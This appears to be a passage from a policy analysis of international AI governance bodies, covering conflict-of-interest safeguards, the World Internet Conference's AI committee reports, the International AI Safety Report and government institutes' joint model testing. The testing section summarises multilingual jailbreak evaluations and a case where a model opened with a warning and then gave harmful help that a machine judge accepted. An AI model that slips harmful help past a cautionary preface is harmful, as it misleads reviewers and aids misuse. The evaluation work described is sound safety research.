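But research and accountability are hard to separate. If a platform tests five companies' models and one does badly, the published result is a judgement on that company, even if the platform calls it research. The company has the same reasons to weaken or delay the result as a palm oil producer facing an inspection. Membership can also make a company look responsible when nobody has checked its conduct. A research platform should therefore forbid members from presenting membership as proof of safety, and leave formal compliance decisions to a body the members don't fund. The Partnership on AI's plan to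 track summit promises will test this separation, since it would be reporting on companies that help fund it.

### Safeguards and their costs

Conflict-of-interest rules should cover everyone who chooses topics, writes reports or reviews them. These people would publish their employers, shareholdings and research grants from, say, the past three years, and take no part in decisions about a company that pays them. This would shrink the pool of experts, because many of the people who know most about advanced models work for a developer or own shares in one. They should still be able to contribute evidence and comments, but not cast the deciding vote. The platform should also publish the topics it rejected, with reasons. This takes a few hours a year and would have answered the question about the Partnership's early agenda.

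**Editorial control** means that the researchers decide what the report says. A company that provided a model could have 30 days to correct errors and point out trade secrets or dangerous details, but no veto. Researchers sometimes have good reason to withhold details, since a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. They can then report that the safeguards failed and publish the method once the company has fixed them. Both sides have to sign these terms before testing begins, when nobody knows whose reputation the results will hurt.

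Some companies will refuse to give the platform access to their models unless they can veto what it publishes. The platform then has to choose between accepting the veto and studying only what is publicly available. Studying public models is usually better, because readers of a favourable report can't tell whether a company with a veto blocked unfavourable ones.

**A right to publish dissent** lets a member add a short signed statement to a report. This makes compromise less damaging, because the main text can stay cautious while readers still learn who wanted more. It might have made the Partnership's papers more useful to Access Now, although it would not have changed how companies behaved. Companies could also use the right to cast doubt on an inconvenient finding. Limiting statements to one page and requiring evidence would keep this manageable.

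**Paid participation** matters because a company can send a salaried expert to every meeting, while a small charity that sends someone loses a person it needs for other work. Suppose a platform pays 12 civil society participants US$500 a day for 15 days a year and covers two trips each at US$2,500. Fees would come to US$90,000 and travel to US$60,000. The total of US$150,000 is the cost of one research project in the hypothetical budget for GPAI's successors. The money should come from a common fund at a fixed rate, so that no company chooses which critics get paid.

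Civil society groups need votes on the research programme as well as payment, because payment alone would let them speak without influencing decisions, as in New Delhi. Giving them votes will make some companies less willing to join, especially if the platform wants to study their unreleased models. A platform could reduce this concern by letting only a small technical group see confidential material, while the wider membership chooses the research questions and receives a public report.

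Founders who can't get all four safeguards should insist on editorial control, because without it a result can be suppressed before outsiders hear about it. Conflicts of interest, missing dissent and unpaid critics also make research worse, but outsiders can often spot these faults and allow for them.

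## From seminar to published report at the World Internet Conference

A platform can also depend on a government, which raises different doubts than company funding does. The World Internet Conference, which holds its main summit in Wuzhen every year, has close ties to the Chinese state. Since 2024 it has had an AI committee that runs seminars and publishes joint research. The committee's safety programme has released three reports, each at the event it had named in advance. These reports show that a conference can produce research between meetings, but outsiders can learn little about how the work was done.

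### Who runs the Conference

By 2026 the Wuzhen summit had met for 13 consecutive years, but the World Internet Conference, the organisation behind it, says it was established as an international organisation in July 2022. It is based in Beijing and names six founders, five of them Chinese: GSMA, a London-based association of mobile phone operators; CNCERT, China's computer emergency response centre; CNNIC, which manages Chinese domain names; the companies Alibaba and Tencent; and Zhijiang Lab, a research laboratory.

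Zhuang Rongwen chaired the Conference when it founded its AI committee, and he also headed the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. China's premier, Li Qiang, gave the keynote at the 2026 summit. World Journal's *烏鎮峰會／李強提AI治理提倡議 反對構建「數位鐵幕」* (2026) reports that the head of the Communist Party's propaganda department also attended the opening.

The overlap extends to what the Conference publishes. Li called for cooperation on technology that empowers people (through open source, among other means), trust and control, balanced access, and open dialogue. The summit's main document, an initiative on open AI, covers almost the same four subjects. *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) lists the initiative's themes as openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit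 and inclusiveness.

The initiative is separate from the committee's research, so this doesn't show that officials dictate the reports. But the people who write them work for a host whose most prominent text follows government policy closely, and they will know what that policy is.

### How the committee chooses people

The Specialized Committee on Artificial Intelligence held its first meeting in Wuzhen on 20 November 2024, with over 170 members from companies, research institutes, think tanks, professional associations and international organisations. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper that hosts many of the Conference's announcements, called it the Conference's first permanent specialised branch. The committee runs three programmes, on standards, industry, and AI safety and governance. A year later it had over 190 members, according to China Daily (2025).

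The founding meeting adopted working rules and a "list of proposed candidates". It then elected Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, as chief chairman. Four of the six chairs came from Chinese organisations. The other two were Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Schahram Dustdar of TU Wien in Vienna. The committee also appointed 24 vice-chairs and eight advisors. China Daily's account does not mention who drew up the list or whether anyone stood against the candidates, so the election may have been a formality.

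Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh lead the AI Safety and Governance Program. Zeng directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and sat on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh runs a research programme on AI at the University of Cambridge and was the founding executive director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

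Below them, the World Internet Conference lists 24 member organisations, 12 invited experts and one observer, the Chinese AI developer MiniMax. Of the 24 organisations, 21 are based in China and 13 are companies. The organisations include China's three big telecom operators and the online arms of state television and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Four of the experts are from outside China, including two German professors, and another three are from Hong Kong.

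The programme is multi-stakeholder in that government bodies, companies and researchers all take part. Civil society is the least represented group. The list includes associations for cloud security and cybersecurity, but no organisation that campaigns for human rights, workers or consumers.

### Three reports on a conference timetable

Each report starts with a seminar on its topic or outline and ends with a launch at one of the Conference's summits.

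| Report | First seminar | Review of the draft | Release | Days from first seminar to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Governing AI for Good and for All* | 17 January 2025 | 20 March 2025 | 14 April 2025, Hong Kong | 87 |
| *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* | 20 June 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 8 November 2025, Wuzhen | 141 |
| *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* | 20 March 2026 | Not known | 2–5 November 2026, Wuzhen | 227 to 230 |

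The first cycle began less than two months after the committee was founded. On 17 January 2025, more than 30 experts discussed the year's work plan, and a member of the committee's office presented two research topics, according to China Daily. One was AI governance and sustainable development, for the first half of the year. The other was the design of a global framework for AI safety and governance. The committee set out this plan before the programme had published anything, and completed both topics within ten months.

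Zeng brought an outline of the first report to that meeting, so some work must have preceded it. Still, 87 days is very little time for a research project. It was enough for the drafters to collect and arrange existing material, much of it from the programme's own members. According to China Daily, China Mobile presented a medical emergency model for rural areas at the March seminar, Tencent's foundation presented a wildlife project, and Lenovo presented a science museum. The draft contained more than 30 such case studies. Companies know their own projects best but are the least likely to report that one failed.

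The finished report was more about development than safety. China Daily's *WIC releases report on AI governance* (2025) summarises the report's argument that the old "digital divide" between countries is becoming an "intelligence divide", and that richer countries should work with poorer ones on affordable ways to build AI skills and capacity. This focus matched the January plan. But people who judge the programme by its name would have expected something on the risks of advanced models, which came only in the later reports.

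The second cycle was slower and had an extra step. Participants discussed only the outline at the June seminar, then a full draft at the September seminar. The drafters then had 57 days to respond before the launch, compared with 25 days for the first report.

The main advantage of attaching a committee to a conference is that a fixed launch date keeps the work on schedule. The date also limits the kind of research the committee can do. People with other full-time jobs cannot design, run and check a new set of experiments on AI models in 141 days, and a team that found a serious problem in September would still have been under pressure to launch in November.

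### What the second report contains

*Advancing a Global Framework* is about 40 pages long and has 123 footnotes. Zeng, Wang and colleagues organise it around four questions:

- How can countries prepare for AI risks that are hard to predict?
- How can global rules be fair to countries at very different stages of development?
- How can governments, companies, researchers and the public divide the work without leaving gaps?
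- How can a global system survive geopolitical and ideological conflict?

They begin with a survey of what governments and international bodies have already done. The survey is unusually broad, covering strategies and declarations from the African Union, the Arab League, Southeast Asia and Latin America as well as the familiar texts from the EU, the G7 and the AI summits. An official from a small country could use it as a directory.

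The next step is a comparison with five fields that already have global institutions.

| Field | Institution | What AI governance could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspections combined with technical help |
| Climate | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Repeated scientific assessments that inform policy |
| Trade | World Trade Organization | A procedure for settling disputes |
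| Health | World Health Organization | Early warning and a joint emergency response |
| Aviation and shipping | ICAO and IMO, two UN agencies | Common standards and accident investigation |

Zeng and colleagues admit that AI differs too much from these fields for anyone to copy their institutions outright. But they describe how each institution is meant to work and say little about how well it does. The clearest example is the trade system, which they praise for its binding procedure for settling disputes. They do not mention that the system's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because one large member of the system had blocked appointments, leaving too few people to hear them. Anyone designing a dispute procedure for AI would want to know how one member was able to do that.

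After the June seminar, the Conference said the team would carry out literature reviews, field studies and data analysis. The published report contains extensive literature review but no account of any field study. Its figures come from other publications. One chart, based on an OECD database, shows recorded AI incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Such counts also rise when more people look for incidents, so they are a poor measure of how much more dangerous AI has become.

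The report contains small errors that a careful reviewer would have caught, even though people from more than 40 organisations contributed text or comments. To show a rise in malicious uses of AI and cyberattacks, it cites 11,079 incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded between July 2023 and June 2024, but a single year's total can't show a rise. Zeng and colleagues also credit the OECD with launching the Global Partnership on AI, which was a Canadian and French project that the OECD hosted.

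The report is therefore chiefly a review of existing work. Its most original part is an appendix that lists 25 problems, proposes a mechanism for each and names a precedent from another field. The proposals include:

- an international network to track new AI capabilities and warn of risks
- shared tools and platforms for testing models
- an emergency procedure through which countries could jointly suspend dangerous research or halt the release of a model
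- development funds for AI in poorer countries
- regular assessments of how far each country keeps its commitments, with consequences for its reputation

A new platform under the United Nations, with a mandate from the General Assembly, would stand above all of these. It would start by coordinating the UN's existing bodies and could later acquire oversight powers through international conventions.

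Chinese companies and institutions close to the state helped produce the report, which makes its call for an emergency procedure notable. The report discusses threats to human survival and accepts that governments may need to stop AI research, when it could have covered only fraud and fake videos.

However, the appendix is incomplete as a plan. It has columns for the problem, mechanism, expected result and precedent, but none for a deadline, cost or first step, and only a few entries name an organisation that should act. Zeng and colleagues have largely produced new statements, and someone else would have to write the work plans needed to act on them.

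### What the seminars changed

The Conference's accounts of its seminars record what experts asked for, so their requests can be compared with the final report. In June 2025, according to China Daily, they wanted a framework that could adapt quickly and a system that matched the response to the level of risk. The final report includes both. It proposes that experts handle routine risks, specialised international bodies join in for risks in their fields, and national leaders meet over the most serious ones.

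China Daily reports that in September the experts asked for three improvements: a deeper analysis of how existing practices overlap and differ, more "targeted and operational" recommendations, and a better balance between foresight and feasibility. The comparison of five fields and the appendix look like responses to the first two. But the draft already reviewed international mechanisms and proposed measures, so the drafters may have planned both parts before the experts' requests. The report at best half met the request for operational detail, because it makes 25 proposals without a deadline.

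Readers would have to compare the drafts to know what the seminars changed, but the Conference doesn't quote from the drafts in its accounts. It lists the requests and says that the drafters will "systematically" consider the feedback. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Zeng and colleagues recommend as a model, publishes its drafts with reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, and a committee with a few dozen reviewers could do the same with a spreadsheet.

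Even if the seminars change little in the text, they give members a reason to read the draft before it carries their names. They also bring Chinese developers and European academics into the same discussion, which few other platforms do. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, for example, does not include China. Press releases do not show whether anyone at these seminars has changed their mind about a risk.

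Chinese institutions have continued to do most of the writing. The writing group for the second report had 14 members: five, including Zeng, from the Beijing institute and related laboratories, seven from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two from the Conference's own staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh is listed as co-lead but not as a member of the writing group. Ten of the 44 organisations whose people contributed text or comments are outside China. Foreign experts who contribute in this way can suggest changes to the text but have less say over what the report covers.

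### The frontier-risk report

The third report comes closest to what most researchers mean by AI safety. On 20 March 2026, the committee held a symposium in Beijing with more than 50 experts to discuss the report's outline. The World Internet Conference said the report would analyse where countries agree and disagree about the risks of the most advanced AI, and whether existing governance could adapt to them. People from the OECD, UNESCO and the World Intellectual Property Organization also attended, which suggests that the programme's reach has grown.

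Two of the keynote speakers were committee vice-chairs from QiAnXin and 360, both Chinese cybersecurity companies. At the Wuzhen summit that November, QiAnXin warned that AI models could now find and exploit network vulnerabilities in hours instead of months, according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). Such firms have useful evidence from real attacks, but they also sell protection against them, so their advice on which risks deserve priority should be checked against independent sources.

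The committee published on time again. In *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕 达成多项成果共识*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Tang (2026) lists the frontier report among those released during the summit. The report appears in the same sentence as a guide to e-commerce in developing countries, and Tang doesn't describe its findings.

The initiative on open AI, which contains 18 proposals, received far more attention than the frontier report. Science and Technology Daily's English summary of the summit presents the initiative as the notable outcome and does not mention the report. This is unsurprising, as journalists usually prefer a new initiative to a long study. But it shows how a conference encourages its own committee to produce declarations, which suit a closing press conference, over reports, which need readers in the months after the 1,800 guests have left.

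The Conference said in March that the frontier study would be the first in a series of annual reports, a more demanding promise than any it had made before. A series can track how risks and policies change if each edition uses the same categories and revisits earlier claims. If each edition instead starts from a new theme chosen to match that year's summit, the reports will be separate surveys.

### How much confidence the work deserves

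The committee has solved some problems that the AI summits have not. It has a permanent host, an office and a programme that carries over from year to year. The same two people led it from the first planning seminar in January 2025 to at least the symposium of March 2026. Members know roughly when the next report is due and where it will appear. Many of the climate initiatives that Kuramochi and colleagues studied never produced a relevant output, so three reports in about 19 months is a good rate.

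Having a co-lead from Cambridge also helps. Ó hÉigeartaigh could damage his reputation outside China by lending his name to propaganda, and he can introduce foreign researchers to Chinese colleagues they would otherwise rarely meet. But he is one of two leads in a programme whose host, staff and drafters are mostly Chinese. How far he can insist on a change depends on rules that the Conference has not set out in its announcements.

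State backing probably also helps with continuity, since a body whose 2026 summit the premier addressed is unlikely to lose official support. It can also attract companies and ministers that a university project could not. The drawback is its influence on what gets criticised. Zeng and colleagues write at length about export controls, technological blockades and "small cliques" that set exclusive rules, all standard complaints in Chinese foreign policy, and attribute them to unnamed countries. They present Chinese rules as useful examples, including rules for generative AI from the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator whose head was chairing the Conference when the committee began.

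They also discuss companies that profile users and criminals who fake videos, but not governments that use AI to monitor or censor their citizens. As with the Partnership on AI's early silence on corporate power, this omission doesn't prove that anyone blocked the subject. The recommendations may also be sensible even if Beijing agrees with them. Many governments outside China want a larger role for the United Nations, and American researchers have criticised export controls too. But this programme is unlikely to test the arguments that Beijing prefers.

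Zeng (2026) takes a similar position in *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management*, an article for the state-run Global Times. He credits China with "unique institutional advantages" in governing AI and faults most existing intergovernmental bodies for neglecting poorer countries. His complaint about poorer countries has some basis. The report cites a UN count in which 118 of 193 member states had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. But Zeng is the lead author, and his public position on the central question is a good reason to have outsiders review the work.

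It isn't clear that any standing platform has turned conference statements into sustained research. The second report does not describe how the drafters selected their sources, who paid for the work or whether anyone outside the programme reviewed it. Most people at the September seminar came from organisations that the report lists as contributors. Most of what is known about the process comes from the Conference itself. In its launch announcement, carried by China Daily (2025), the Conference claims that experts "unanimously acknowledged the integrity and constructiveness of the Report", although a rigorous review of a 40-page policy document normally produces some criticism.

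Zeng and colleagues list the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul as an achievement and note that many leading companies have published safety frameworks, but they don't examine who kept the commitments, which a tougher reviewer might have done. MiniMax, a contributor to the report and an observer in the programme, signed the commitments, but METR found that it had published no framework. The programme had access to MiniMax's staff and could at least have asked them why.

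Some participants may not want the committee to do that kind of work. Hu Naying, a researcher at a Chinese government-affiliated institute who contributed to the second report, said at the 2026 summit that bodies such as the UN's telecommunications agency should produce technical standards, while Wuzhen should bring different groups together and build consensus. *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also quotes an official from that agency who hoped Wuzhen would do more to coordinate standards.

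A broad review with mild conclusions is reasonable if the aim is consensus, and the lack of new data then matters less. But consensus is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous, and a text that every member can accept tends to leave out findings that one of them would dispute. The plan for the frontier report was more promising in this respect because it included disagreements about risk. If two leads, one based in Beijing and one in Cambridge, set out precisely where their experts disagree and what evidence would change their minds, they would give governments an account that neither could easily produce alone.

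The committee could earn more trust while keeping its host and timetable by naming its funders, publishing the September draft next to the November text, and asking two or three critics from outside the membership to sign their reviews. It could also move some of the writing to Cambridge or another foreign partner, which would be harder but would make the joint leadership visible in the text. The Chinese government is unlikely to step back from the Conference, but none of these changes requires it to.

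## Scientific reports and joint testing set up by summits

Like the Wuzhen committee's reviews, the International AI Safety Report summarises existing evidence for governments and includes contributions from Chinese experts. But the Report began with a summit. In November 2023 the countries at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI, and the British government commissioned one. In May 2024, around the Seoul summit, governments announced a network of their new AI safety institutes, which later tested models together. The Report and the network are the clearest cases of summit decisions leading to technical work that continued after the meetings ended.

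### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Report and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people write it with him, most of them from universities and research institutes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, describe how a draft becomes a finished text:

1. Outside specialists comment on early drafts of the chapters.
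2. The full draft goes to an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
3. The writers and the chair decide which comments to accept.

Governments nominate reviewers for the Report but can't veto its findings, whereas they can at GPAI. Bengio's arrangement is better for candour, but governments have not endorsed the text, so a minister who dislikes a conclusion can ignore it. The Report also makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps governments accept an arrangement they don't control.

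The panel for the 2026 edition has nominees from the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The United States backed the first edition but is missing from the second. The report still draws on American expertise, since its writers include people from Stanford, Harvard and MIT, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all supplied reviewers. The US absence is mainly a political loss, because the government with the most influence over these companies no longer has a nominee who is supposed to promote the findings at home.

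Bengio and colleagues name 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations as reviewers, although the second group includes NASSCOM, which represents India's software industry. Readers can see who commented, but not what they asked for or what the writers rejected. However, under the rules described in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the writers should explain where experts differ and can record dissenting views if they fail to reach a consensus.

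The secretariat is based in Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), with help from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff from UK AISI and five from Mila. At the US$200,000 per employee assumed in the hypothetical budget for GPAI's successors, 14 full-time staff would cost US$2.8 million a year, though the true cost could be much lower because some of them may work on the Report only part of the time. Even so, a yearly review of this size needs a staffed secretariat as well as a chair.

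### Editions to date, and the next one

| Publication | Date | Subject or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul summit |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris summit |
| First key update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for risks |
| Second key update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi summit |

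The two short updates were not part of the original plan. Bengio explained in the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that a single yearly publication could not keep pace with the field. For example, according to the second full edition, AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, could by then reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. A policymaker who relied on the first edition in December 2025 would therefore have been badly out of date.

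The summits helped by giving the writers a deadline, and the work has now continued through three changes of host, even under hosts who cared less about safety than the British did. India's technology minister wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, although his government's summit was mostly about the uses of AI.

It is less clear what secures a third edition. The Report's mandate comes from the countries at Bletchley Park, but nominating an adviser doesn't commit a government to providing money. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release from the Report's team, names the UK government as the body that commissioned the Report. Britain also owns the copyright and supplies most of the secretariat. Nobody seems to have publicly committed to fund the Report for several more years, so its future depends largely on the UK government's budget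 and, to a lesser extent, on one scientist's willingness to continue. It would be much safer if even five or six of the 29 countries agreed in writing to share the cost.

### Testing two models in ten languages

The institute network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as in early 2025: nine countries, including the United States, and the European Union. The members have published three joint tests, starting with a pilot in November 2024 that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led.

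The second test, from February 2025, best shows how the network works. Most companies develop their safeguards mainly in English, so the institutes wanted to know whether these also work in other languages. They also examined whether an AI model can judge the results reliably, since paying people to read thousands of answers in ten languages is slow and expensive. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account.

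The institutes took 699 English prompts from three public collections. Of these, 251 were attempts at jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another 148 concerned private or sensitive information, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Some prompts were harmless, to check that the models did not refuse everything. People and software then translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. A few languages got only part of the set.

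Singapore's institute ran all the prompts through two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model rated each answer as acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm. People at the participating institutes then rated the same answers, and their ratings overrode the model's where the two differed. Japan and Australia repeated the test in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems to see whether the technical setup affected the results.

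On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. Answers in other languages were generally a little worse than those in English, by no more than about 10–15%. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave an acceptable answer to only about half of these prompts. On privacy, however, answers in English were worse than those in several other languages.

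The more useful finding is that the machine judge disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. If the Japanese reviewers checked both models' answers to all 699 prompts, the Japanese rate comes to about 264 disagreements. The disagreements usually arose when an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. For example, one prompt was a question about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a stated address. The model explained what the test would require and suggested asking a lawyer. The machine judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

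The machine's disagreement rate in Japanese was larger than the biggest gap between English and the other languages, so a study that relied on the machine alone to save money could easily have ranked the languages wrongly.

The percentages themselves are less reliable. The reported results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers. The Canadian institute translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer tested misuse. Vij and colleagues say both tested models have 20–30 billion parameters, a measure of a model's size, but Mistral Large has 123 billion. Either the name or the size must be wrong, which makes the work harder to repeat.

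These weaknesses don't make the exercise a failure, because its main aim was to improve methods rather than to grade the two models. Vij and colleagues acknowledge most of them and recommend several runs, better cultural adaptation of the prompts and clearer rules for borderline answers.

### The third test, and who did the work

The network published its third test, which covered agents, on 17 July 2025 during a meeting in Vancouver. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Britain led the other, on cybersecurity.

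The agents did poorly on fraud and leaks. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. These figures can't be compared directly with those from February because the models and tasks were different. The testers used two machine judges instead of one, and these disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases.

In the cybersecurity part, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU tested two open models as agents on public hacking exercises and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), barely increased their successes. The agents also ran into software faults on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may underestimate their abilities.

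The third test built on the second in ways that outsiders can trace, which is rare for bodies that come out of summits. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report, credits the earlier test for the addition of a second machine judge, more detailed human reviews and an experiment with translating the judges' instructions.

But only some members can do this work on their own, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which compared each institute's role in the three tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The machine judges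 were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyans were best placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the judges.

Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Canada is a rich country with plenty of AI researchers, so money alone does not explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. This would make each exercise slower and harder to coordinate, but the network would depend less on Singapore and Britain.

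### What changed with American policy

The United States helped lead the pilot. Vij and colleagues do not list it among the participants in the multilingual test, but Adan and colleagues count it as a member of the wider February exercise, which also covered cybersecurity. It did not take part in the third exercise. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

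The network also dropped "Safety" from its name. Members confirmed the new name and mandate in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, and Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain took over as coordinator. American preferences probably played a part in the new name, but Britain had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025.

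The change has had some advantages. Governments can cooperate on "measurement" even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the United States remains a member. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, it had just completed its first guidance for organisations that test other people's models. UK AISI describes the guidance as a complement to a document from NIST, the American standards agency. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and find faults in the test itself. The institutes had struggled with much of this in their own exercises.

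The joint tests seem to have stopped. The network published three in about eight months, but Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found none after July 2025. The United States is probably not the cause, since the third and largest test went ahead without it. The institutes may have been busy testing new models at home, or may have decided to write down what they had learned before continuing. The members plan more guidance, particularly on agents, but UK AISI's account of their plans mentions no fourth test.

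Guidance takes fewer resources to produce than a test and may reach more people. But the institutes learned from testing, in which people read the models' answers, that automated judges miss harmful answers that come after polite warnings. If the institutes stop testing together, their guidance will gradually become based on models that nobody uses any more.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came from a conference rather than a summit decision, and no standing body is responsible for carrying it out. In April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers and officials alongside a large machine learning conference. The planning committee, which included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Dawn Song, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, led the drafting. Participants commented on the draft, and the final text appeared in May.

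The Consensus sorts research problems into three groups: how to assess the risks of a system, how to build one that people can trust, and how to monitor and control it once it is running. It does not rank these problems by urgency, despite the word "priorities" in its title. It also identifies work that competing companies and countries could share because all would benefit, such as developing ways to verify that a system is safe. Getting leading American and Chinese researchers to agree on such a list was an achievement.

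The Consensus has no budget, funder or date for a progress review. Researchers have worked on many of the listed problems since, but this is weak evidence of its influence, because most of them were already popular subjects. Singapore's institute, for example, ran its multilingual test two months before the conference. Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred, who contributed to the Consensus, had worked on that test. The Frontier Model Forum's fund pays for research on monitoring agents, but it dates from 2023.

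Nobody appears to have published a systematic check of which items on the list have attracted money and which remain neglected. One researcher could do this cheaply each year by comparing the list with new grants and papers and publishing the gaps. Funders could then use the list to find neglected work. At present, they can cite it in support of almost any technical safety project they already wanted to fund.

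### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The UN now has the kind of scientific panel on AI that Canada and France had in mind before their idea became GPAI. In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss how to respond. The panel has no regulatory powers. Its members come from every region and serve independently of any government, company or institution. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

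The panel released its first report, a preliminary one, on 1 July 2026, and a full assessment is due in 2027. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven areas it covers, from the science of AI and its economic effects to human rights, culture and child safety. Some of the findings are about who has the means to govern AI. According to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, while most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the newest models.

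The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after the report came out. That left most governments too little time to use the report in preparing their positions, since officials usually need weeks to agree on what a minister will say. If the panel wants its 2027 assessment to influence a meeting, it should publish at least two months ahead.

The format of the Dialogue limits what it can achieve. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. If each state spoke for five minutes, the speeches alone would take about 16 hours, roughly all of a two-day meeting. But the format also gives a hearing to countries with no seat in the institute network and no nominee on Bengio's other panel.

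In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis had hoped for much more from the Dialogue. He wanted it to develop shared norms, measurable indicators and ways of holding countries to account, and to decide whether global rules should be voluntary or binding. These aims are reasonable for a decade of negotiations but too ambitious for two days.

### Whether the bodies duplicate one another

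Komaitis also alleges duplication, or at least a failure to coordinate. The New Delhi Declaration mentions neither the UN panel nor the Dialogue, although both already existed and the Dialogue was less than five months away. He sees a risk that parallel initiatives will develop in isolation. The crowded schedule in the summer of 2026 supports his concern. Tanner and colleagues list what took place in about six weeks: a G7 summit attended by AI executives, the Dialogue, two large UN technology meetings and preparations for China's World AI Conference, where the Chinese government was promoting another organisation for AI cooperation.

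The two reports also overlap in content. In February, Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose the wrong measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late. In July, the UN panel identified a nearly identical problem as the central challenge for policymakers. This is unsurprising, since the two bodies share a chair and rely on much of the same research.

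The usual reply is that they serve different readers, and a comparison gives it some support.

| | Subject | Who takes part | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Yearly review, with updates |
| Institute network | How to test models | Ten government bodies | Joint tests, now guidance |
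| Singapore Consensus | Technical safety research | Individual researchers and officials | One list of problems |
| UN panel | Seven areas, including economics, rights and culture | 40 experts, reporting to all UN members | Preliminary report, full assessment due in 2027 |

An engineer who tests models will get far more from the network's guidance than from a UN report on AI and culture, while an education ministry in a small country will need the UN report more. The Report's team has also reduced the overlap by dropping the first edition's sections on bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. Velasco and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that the summits filled a gap by concentrating on the most advanced systems, and that organisers should align their schedules with those of the UN and the institutes.

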